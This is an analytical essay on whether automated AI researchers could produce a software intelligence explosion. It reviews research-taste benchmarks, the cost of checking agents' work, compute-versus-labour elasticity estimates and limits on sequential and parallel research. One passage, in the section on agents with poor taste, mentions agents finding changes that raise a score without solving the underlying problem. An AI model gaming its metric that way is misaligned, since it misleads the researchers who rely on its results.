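In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is enormous. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's index, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

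These ratios are partly due to Naam's method. The long horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real work. People can complete most of METR's tasks, but some requests from a company's researchers may be impossible, as Naam acknowledges. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%.

Still, 12 minutes is surprisingly short for agents that finish nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. With the slope in the earlier example, a 50% horizon of two and a half hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about half an hour. If the OpenAI figures describe similar agents, task length predicts success less well in real work than in METR's suite. The kind of task probably matters more, as the difference between checking training runs and writing inference code suggests.

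### Testing research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and interpreting the results. It is hard to test because there is usually no answer key. Newsroom America reports that in one part of METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

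*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' judgement of research proposals against the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote groups of proposals on a range of questions. Four researchers scored each group's proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researchers felt strongly confident. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

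With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 is hard to distinguish from a coin flip, although it does seem to be worse than the researchers. But the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. Some of the disagreements arose because one of them had misread a proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* complained that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

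Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A specific bias like this might be easier to train away than a general lack of taste.

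Being good at other work doesn't seem to give a model good research taste, though. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here. The margin of error is too large to show that they have worse taste than Fable 5.

Other benchmarks take their correct answers from peer review or citations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals, using peer reviewers' assessments to label whether the methods were sound. They worry that agents that can't filter out unsound proposals will carry out flawed research on a larger scale. The TastyBench test in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* estimates how much a paper helped the field from how quickly it gathered citations. This doesn't require a panel of experts, but papers also gather citations because their topic is fashionable.

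### How agents with poor taste can beat experts

Other evidence looks much better for AI. P-Zero Research reports a preliminary finding that a recent model did as well as experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Humans wrote the scoring rules, and the agents did far better than two human researchers.

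These results are compatible with TASTE if an agent can make up for poor taste by testing many more ideas. Suppose that 5% of an agent's ideas work, compared with 30% of an expert's. If the agent can test 50 ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An expert with time to test three has a 66% chance. But if each test needs so much computing power that the agent can also test only three ideas, its chance falls to 14%.

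The agent also needs a score that measures the right thing. The more ideas it tries, the more likely it is to find one that raises the score without solving the underlying problem, or that works only in the test setting. Something like the latter problem may have occurred in Anthropic's supervision experiment, since the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A model's score on TASTE measures how often it agrees with experienced researchers, whose preferences between untested proposals may not be a good guide to what works. But there is no obvious alternative to relying on their judgement where testing is impossible. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks from future AI systems.

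Research that makes models more capable often produces a numerical result, such as a new training method's benchmark score. AI may therefore speed up that work more than it speeds up safety research, much of which produces no such result. For the same reason, progress on benchmarks could accelerate even if models remain poor judges of what to study.

### When people have to check everything

If researchers can't trust an agent's output, they have to spend time checking it. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one, and the person does the job by hand if the attempt has failed. With a success rate of p, the job takes 1 + 3 × (1 − p) hours of human time on average. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's success rates and compares the results with those for a job that a program can check instantly.

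| Agent's success rate | Speedup with an hour of human checking | Speedup with an instant automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.92x | 1.33x |
| 46% | 1.15x | 1.85x |
| 79% | 1.84x | 4.8x |
| 100% | 3x | no human time needed |

At a 25% success rate, the agent wastes more time than it saves, much as AI did for the experienced developers in METR's first trial. Even a perfect agent makes people only three times as productive if they still check all its work. Each check takes an hour, so one person can check only eight of these jobs in an eight-hour day, however many agents are working.

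Research results can take much longer to check than code. If an experiment shows no improvement, the idea may be bad, or the agent may have introduced a bug or chosen the wrong settings. Finding out which could take as long as running the experiment properly. Researchers could check only a sample of the results, but that is risky if later experiments build on a mistake the sample missed.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it said people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is partly a deliberate choice to keep humans in control, so better models would not necessarily change it.

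### Copies with the same blind spots

AI systems could reduce the checking by checking each other, but agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to 101 copies of one model, because they learned the same things in training and whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others.

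On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each of six attempts had an independent 50% chance of success, it would fail all six on only one task in 64. Some of the tasks it always failed are probably hard for everyone, but giving the same model another attempt at them was still of little use.

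If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average judgement of n copies is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent judges, and a million copies are worth just under two. So a company with a million AI researchers might have plenty of labour but very little independent judgement, quite apart from the difficulty of coordinating them.

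Human researchers also share blind spots, since they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. But they have different backgrounds, and the researchers who discussed their TASTE scores sometimes caught each other's misreadings. A company could get some of this variety by using models from several developers, or by giving each agent different information. That would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and they learn from much of the same text.

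### Which gaps are closing

Models are still improving quickly on work with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with the help of a randomly assigned model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task that was well suited to AI, but Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

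It is less clear how fast reliability in everyday research is improving. OpenAI says its agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Naam replies that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. But that is only four months of data from one company, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would measure the change in reliability better.

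The evidence on judgement is the most mixed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that guessing could produce. Some language models are among the best at general agent work but near chance at choosing between proposals. This is hard to reconcile with forecasting models that treat research taste as a single quantity that rises with general ability.

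P-Zero's result suggests one way companies might close part of this gap. A large laboratory could use its records of past experiments to train a model to predict their results, which would turn one part of taste into a task with checkable answers. This would not teach the model to find problems that nobody has thought to work on, and the records would be less useful for new methods that behave differently. But even a modest improvement in prediction would let researchers skip some experiments that would have failed, which helps most when each experiment uses a lot of chips.

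## When experiments are limited by computing power

No AI company has enough chips to run every experiment its researchers would like. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers this shortage the best objection to a software-only intelligence explosion and examines it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a company gained a million AI researchers overnight but no more chips, it would have far more ideas and code but could run hardly any more experiments.

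Sceptics argue that good ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. An optimist might reply that progress would stay fast because AI systems doing the research would stop wasting chips on bad experiments. But once nobody can improve the experiments any further, progress on a fixed stock of chips has to slow down.

### How labour and compute combine

The strength of this objection depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute. Economists describe relationships of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function:

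Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is the labour of human and AI researchers. The weight α, between zero and one, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It is simplest to measure Y, K and L as multiples of their present values, so all three equal one today.

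The exponent is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work:

ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If ρ is above zero, then σ is above one and the two inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

If ρ is zero, σ is one. The formula would then divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, here Y = K^α × L^(1−α). With equal weights and fixed compute, the pace grows as the square root of labour. Each added unit of labour raises the pace by less, but there is no finite ceiling, because square roots grow without limit.

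If ρ is below zero, then σ is below one and the inputs are complements. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a negative power of a large number is a small fraction. With compute fixed at one, only the first term remains, so the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.5, this limit is (½)^(−2) = 4. Adding AI researchers, however brilliant, could then make software progress at most four times as fast as today.

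The table gives the pace of software progress for equal weights and fixed compute:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3x | 266x | no ceiling |

The results in the column for ten times the labour differ by much less than our uncertainty about how much AI currently helps, so a company could go through its first tenfold increase in labour without learning whether it faced a ceiling of four or no ceiling.

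Even a low ceiling on the pace of progress allows a large change. At four times the present pace, a company would make a year's worth of software progress every three months. Once progress reaches the ceiling, it stops accelerating, and it then slows only because ideas get harder to find.

Assuming equal weights is convenient, but it probably makes the ceilings too high. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly match its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, and they use a central figure of two thirds. Giving compute that weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 7.6 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 at a ρ of −0.5.

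The weight on compute also matters when there is no ceiling. Cotra squared the speedup in software progress to get labour uplift, which amounts to using a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, we have to cube the speedup instead, so software progress that is two to three times as fast implies a labour uplift of 8 to 27. Ho and Whitfill find that the same weight cuts their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

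AI labour also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from what companies buy. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity is 2, a company that wants to keep its costs down will buy 10², or 100, times as much compute per researcher, and compute will take up a larger share of its budget. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will buy only about three times as much, and the share will fall. In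 general,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If we plot compute per researcher against relative prices on logarithmic axes, σ is the slope of the line.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

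But this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Researchers may need their experiments to be close in size to the largest models, because ideas that work in small models often fail in big ones. A company with 100 units of research compute can run ten experiments of ten units each. If its research compute and the size of its largest models both grow fourfold, it has 400 units, but each experiment needs 40, so it can still run only ten.

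In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when allowing for errors in the data. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements, so more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

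The answer reverses because the price of a unit of compute and the price of a full-sized experiment moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. Over the decade, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute rather than wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher, so by that measure companies were readily replacing researchers with compute. But models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it.

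The evidence for either estimate is weak. No company publishes its research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year would make research compute nine times as large as the compute for final training runs. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as training. If the true ratio was not one third but stayed constant, the estimates would not change. If it changed over the years, they would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could then be badly wrong.

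The assumption causes another problem in the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-sized experiments never changes. The regression also has training compute on both sides, which helps to explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. The estimate really measures whether companies' headcounts responded to the price of chips relative to wages, after allowing for growth in training compute, and they barely responded. That might mean that people can't replace experiments, or that companies in a race hired everyone they could find and largely ignored relative prices.

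The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The 27 observations come from only four companies, whose wages and computing costs mostly followed the same trends, so they contain much less information than 27 independent observations would.

The estimate for raw compute also varies with the data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65, so complements are a real possibility. In another check, Whitfill and Wu counted better software as a fall in the price of compute, since it lets the same chips do more, and the estimate fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but a value below one implies complements. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times the present pace, although the margin of error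 also includes values with no ceiling.

The estimate for full-sized experiments stayed close to zero or below it in nearly every check. Even near the top of its margin of error, at about 0.7, the ceiling would be only six. A statistical argument also favours this version. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure, but it changed the answer completely. However, the two versions could also give different answers because both are badly specified.

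Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would help establish the weights but provide little evidence about a ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.33 if ρ is −1, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.41 if it is zero, and no manager can judge such small differences. To learn about a ceiling, companies would have to ask about a hundredfold change, which no manager has experienced.

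### The argument from other industries

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued from the rest of the economy, where labour and physical capital are often complements, because good data on AI is lacking. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they cite a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity at 0.7. They argue that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson could not reproduce that exact conclusion. However, an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights gives a ceiling a little under six. Other estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

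Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress might slow down without new hardware. But the rates could also be similar because both fields received more money and talent at the same time.

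Davidson gives several reasons for not applying the manufacturing figure to AI research. The studies behind such figures typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also mostly measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the elasticity appears to be closer to one. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks rather than decades.

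Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but this effect has no obvious counterpart in a factory.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but we can't derive a better one from them. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rests largely on a judgement that a ceiling below ten is implausible and one below 30 is hard to believe. That judgement comes from talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

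Within this range, the value of ρ makes a difference sooner than Forethought suggests. Forethought sees little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but at 1,000 times the labour, the pace is already 32 times today's in the Cobb-Douglas case and only ten times today's if ρ is −0.2. Either pace would be extraordinary, but the difference matters for forecasting how long the process takes.

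### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Davidson's other replies are about AI research itself. Researchers need information from experiments, and chips are only a means of getting it. In the formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to K. If K stands for useful experiments, and researchers learn to get ten times as many from the same chips, a ceiling of four rises to 40. So progress can still accelerate when elasticity is low if AI keeps increasing the number of useful experiments researchers get from each chip.

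One way to get more out of limited computing power is to run small experiments and use them to predict what will happen in a large model. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-sized one, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs, because it raises the limit on progress only once. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests.

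Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes research in which the value of an improvement depended heavily on scale. The research compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, closer to the size of recent large models, would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient.

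A researcher who ran only the smallest test would have greatly underestimated the transformer. Someone who ran both tests and drew a line through the results would have done much better, which supports Davidson's reply. But nobody trained an LSTM at the largest scale to check, and the line extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others are useful only in large models. For example, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

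Experiments can also become more efficient. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. The same advance may also halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Experiments and research labor then both double, and with constant returns research output doubles too, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. This seriously weakens the simplest form of the objection, which assumes that one input stays fixed.

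The reply doesn't work if experiments have to be run at the scale of the largest models. As Whitfill and Wu note, better software makes the experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor, so a company that uses the gain to build a more capable model can run no more full-sized experiments than before. It could instead keep its models at their present ability and make them cheaper to run. That would give it a much larger AI workforce, but the workforce wouldn't become more capable until the company used the savings to train a better model.

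Finally, AI could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and make fewer mistakes that force a rerun. In tests on six tasks, *PrimeScientist* (2026), an AI research system that plans which directions to pursue, made 112 attempts, compared with 158 for another system, AutoResearch, and its results were as good or better. If every attempt used the same amount of computing power, that would be like having 41% more chips. This is useful, but far from the tenfold gains that would change the argument. PrimeScientist also used some of its tokens for planning rather than experiments.

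*TasteVal* (2026) describes a direct test of this skill. One AI agent has 40 hours on a single chip to get the best score it can. It chooses the experiments, and another agent writes the code. Better choices will increase the number of useful experiments, but only up to a limit. If half of a company's experiments are worthless, avoiding all of them only doubles the useful ones. Larger gains would have to come from experiments no human researcher would have thought of, and models have so far shown little sign of that kind of judgement.

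Davidson also argues that the formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that the most constrained part of research sets the pace of the whole. Researchers can improve AI in several ways, and they need only one that isn't limited by compute. For instance, they could write better software around a model or produce better training data. Epoch AI thinks that data explains much of recent progress, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. But producing such data can also take a lot of compute, and it is unclear how much a company could improve its models with better data alone.

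### What the growth of compute rules out

Greenblatt has a different objection to a low elasticity. The compute available for experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in the 13 years after 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet began the current period of AI research. Greenblatt estimates that research labour grew perhaps 100-fold, after adjusting for the diminishing returns of adding people to a field. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless.

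We can check this by applying the formula to 2012, when there was a million times less compute relative to labour. If ρ is −0.4, the manufacturing value, and labour and compute matter equally today, the formula implies that compute was an extreme bottleneck in 2012, and that doubling the number of AI researchers would have sped up progress by about a quarter of one percent. Few people who remember the field then would believe that. A ρ of −0.2, at the edge of Davidson's range, still gives only 4%, compared with 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case.

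Greenblatt adds that if chips and labour were strong complements, companies should have spent a smaller share of their money on chips as chips got cheaper, but the share rose. The same pattern in Whitfill and Wu's data led to the estimate of 2.58, so it is not separate evidence, but it is easier to trust than the exact figure.

In another of Greenblatt's examples, a company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's typical employee. The company would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. Greenblatt thinks it would be a strange coincidence if making researchers better and faster stopped helping at exactly OpenAI's current level. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about a tenfold cut in the number or speed of today's researchers.

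This example is weaker than the historical argument, because the formula allows for such an asymmetry. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress four times slower, while increasing it tenfold makes progress only 2.4 times faster. It is also not entirely a coincidence that labour and compute both matter now, since companies adjust their spending so that neither runs short.

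Davidson accepted the historical argument against a low elasticity for raw compute, but replied that the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is full-sized experiments. The number of these experiments has probably stayed about the same or fallen slightly, rather than growing by a factor of 100 million, because the largest training runs grew at least as fast as companies' total compute. A low elasticity is then compatible with the historical record, since neither input has become vastly more plentiful than the other.

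The same fact counts against the most extreme version of the objection. If labour and full-sized experiments were perfect complements, a decade of hiring would have achieved nothing, and software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. It doesn't seem to have slowed. But Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress came from applying a few innovations, such as the transformer, in ever larger training runs. If so, growing compute may have hidden a slowdown in research that would appear if the supply of chips stopped growing.

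### The size of the necessary experiment

Greenblatt's argument and the falling amount of computing power that experiments need together answer the claim that a fixed number of chips must soon hold back AI researchers well, but they don't address the claim that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The only direct reply to that second claim is that smaller experiments are enough, and the evidence for this comes mostly from models far smaller than the ones companies now train. Choosing experiments better helps in either case, but the gains so far are too small to settle the question.

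Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments need this. The companies have records of thousands of ideas that they tested at several sizes, and could check how often the small tests predicted the results of the large ones. Some formal work leaves the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but does not model it.

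The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite the shortage of compute. Epoch AI, which expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, puts the chance of a similar increase at about 15%. Neither doubts that AI researchers could speed up software progress by a smaller factor on the chips companies already have.

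## Work that must be done in sequence

Even a company with all the chips it wanted would have to do some of its research one step after another. This limit could become important because there may be so many automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

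In growth models, the pace of progress is usually proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at ¾, so doubling the researchers makes progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same rule, a millionfold increase would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A year's progress would then take 17 minutes, less time than many single experiments take.

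The rule must stop holding before that point, partly because experiments and training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. A million researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

A training run consists of many small steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each run must still finish its 999th step before it starts its thousandth. The economist Phil Trammell makes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), and adds that shortening each series of steps requires better technology, such as faster chips.

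Research projects have a similar structure. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each designed using the results of the last, and each round takes a day of thought and a day of computing. One researcher finishes in 20 days. Ten researchers can test more ideas in each round, but they still need 20 days. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs 11 days, and one who thinks infinitely fast needs ten. A researcher could finish in under ten days only by shortening the experiments or by predicting some of the results and skipping those rounds.

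A company also could not avoid the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which could only be zero or one, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Researchers have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

A company can use more efficient software to run more copies of a model or to run each copy faster. Both can produce the same number of tokens, but speed helps more when the work must be done in sequence. Forethought suggests that faster models could matter a lot if they did a month's thinking each day.

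Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time the feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which has the same numbers as Yudkowsky's later example, the generation time halves with every doubling of computer speed, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord describes a later version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which speed can grow more slowly. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and so on, infinitely many cycles take a total of about 3.3 years if the first takes two. If the machines are only two, three and four times as fast, and so on, the total grows without limit.

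If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, ability can't become infinite by any particular date. It could still grow faster than exponentially if each generation brought a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. In one scenario he finds plausible, progress accelerates while the cycles get shorter, continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate once they reach the minimum, and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

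### Waiting for a new model to train

Some software improvements, such as better instructions or a cheaper way of running a model, help existing models immediately. Others, such as a better training method, help only models trained with them. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider them the most significant delay of this kind, though they have no direct evidence of how much these runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

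Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training a model, and that each new model doubles the speed of research but training always takes three months. Over four cycles, the research takes 9, 4.5, 2.25 and then 1.1 months, so the whole cycle takes 12, 7.5, 5.25 and then 4.1 months. The company can't complete more than four cycles a year, however fast its research becomes.

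In practice, the company would continue its research while the new model trained, but with only the old model's help. The fixed length of a training run also doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. If three successive models were 2, 4 and 16 times as efficient as their predecessors, efficiency would rise 128-fold in three runs, and growth would be faster than exponential.

Training runs can also get shorter. Forethought gives the example of a company with a two-month training run whose training becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

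Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. On its central assumptions, once AI has automated all the research, software efficiency would have to double about five times without retraining before software progress became twice as fast. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. But if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it delays the fastest scenarios most.

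The same research note describes a simulation with a much longer delay. It starts when AI has fully automated the research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Under one middling set of assumptions, software efficiency becomes infinite after five months if every improvement takes effect at once, though real software would reach some limit first. When the simulation includes time for retraining, reaching that point takes 16 months if training runs initially last 100 days, and ten months if they initially last 30.

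The results differ mainly because the simulation starts with long training runs, while the 20% estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening them as progress sped up. The simulation is more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly. In the simulation, half of the computing power also goes to retraining, which leaves less for research and causes some of the delay.

A company could also avoid much of the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement, such as better tools, often raised performance in a particular domain as much as using more than five times the training compute would. Ord is sceptical that these improvements can continue for long by themselves. An agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but it will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays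 the same.

### Dividing the work

If 1,000 agents each choose at random from 1,000 equally promising projects, about 37% of the projects will get no agents, and many others will get two or more. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models an economy in which firms choose research projects without coordinating. As a result, the firms miss some innovations and the economy grows more slowly.

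A company that controls all its agents can give each one a different project, as long as there are enough projects worth doing. If it has 10,000 agents and only 1,000 such projects, it could split the projects into smaller pieces, but then the agents would have to keep track of each other's work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the observation that the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a million form about 500 billion. Agents could use a shared record instead, but each would still have to find the few results that affected its own work.

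*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also credits Trammell with the point that a growing workforce may first divide up the tasks that are easiest to share. The remaining tasks would be harder to share, so each doubling of the workforce would help less than the last. In the formula, λ would fall as the workforce grew, so an estimate of λ based on thousands of researchers would be too high for millions.

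### Trammell's model

Trammell's argument, published in July 2026, begins by distinguishing research from ordinary production. A car company with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars, because it can build a second identical factory. But if two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

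Standard growth models include some of this waste by setting λ below one, but they still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance as quickly as we like at any moment. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the staff, because they would have to find improvements, make them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once.

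Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as an example. The amount of research effort that counts is then the smaller of two quantities:

E = min(R, P)

Here E is effective research input, R is raw research effort, and P is the most effort a company can use at once with its existing tools. If a company has a million researchers but can use only 10,000 productively, the other 990,000 add nothing until it raises P.

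For a simple example, suppose that R and P start out equal, and that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much effective research as the last, and the first takes four months. Trammell's three cases then depend on how much P grows with each doubling:

| Growth in P per doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings | Months for ten doublings | Result |
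|---|---|---|---|
| 2x or more | 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7 | 15 | The usual explosion |
| 1.75x | 4, 3.4, 2.9, 2.5 | 22 | A slower explosion |
| 1.5x | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 | Steady growth |

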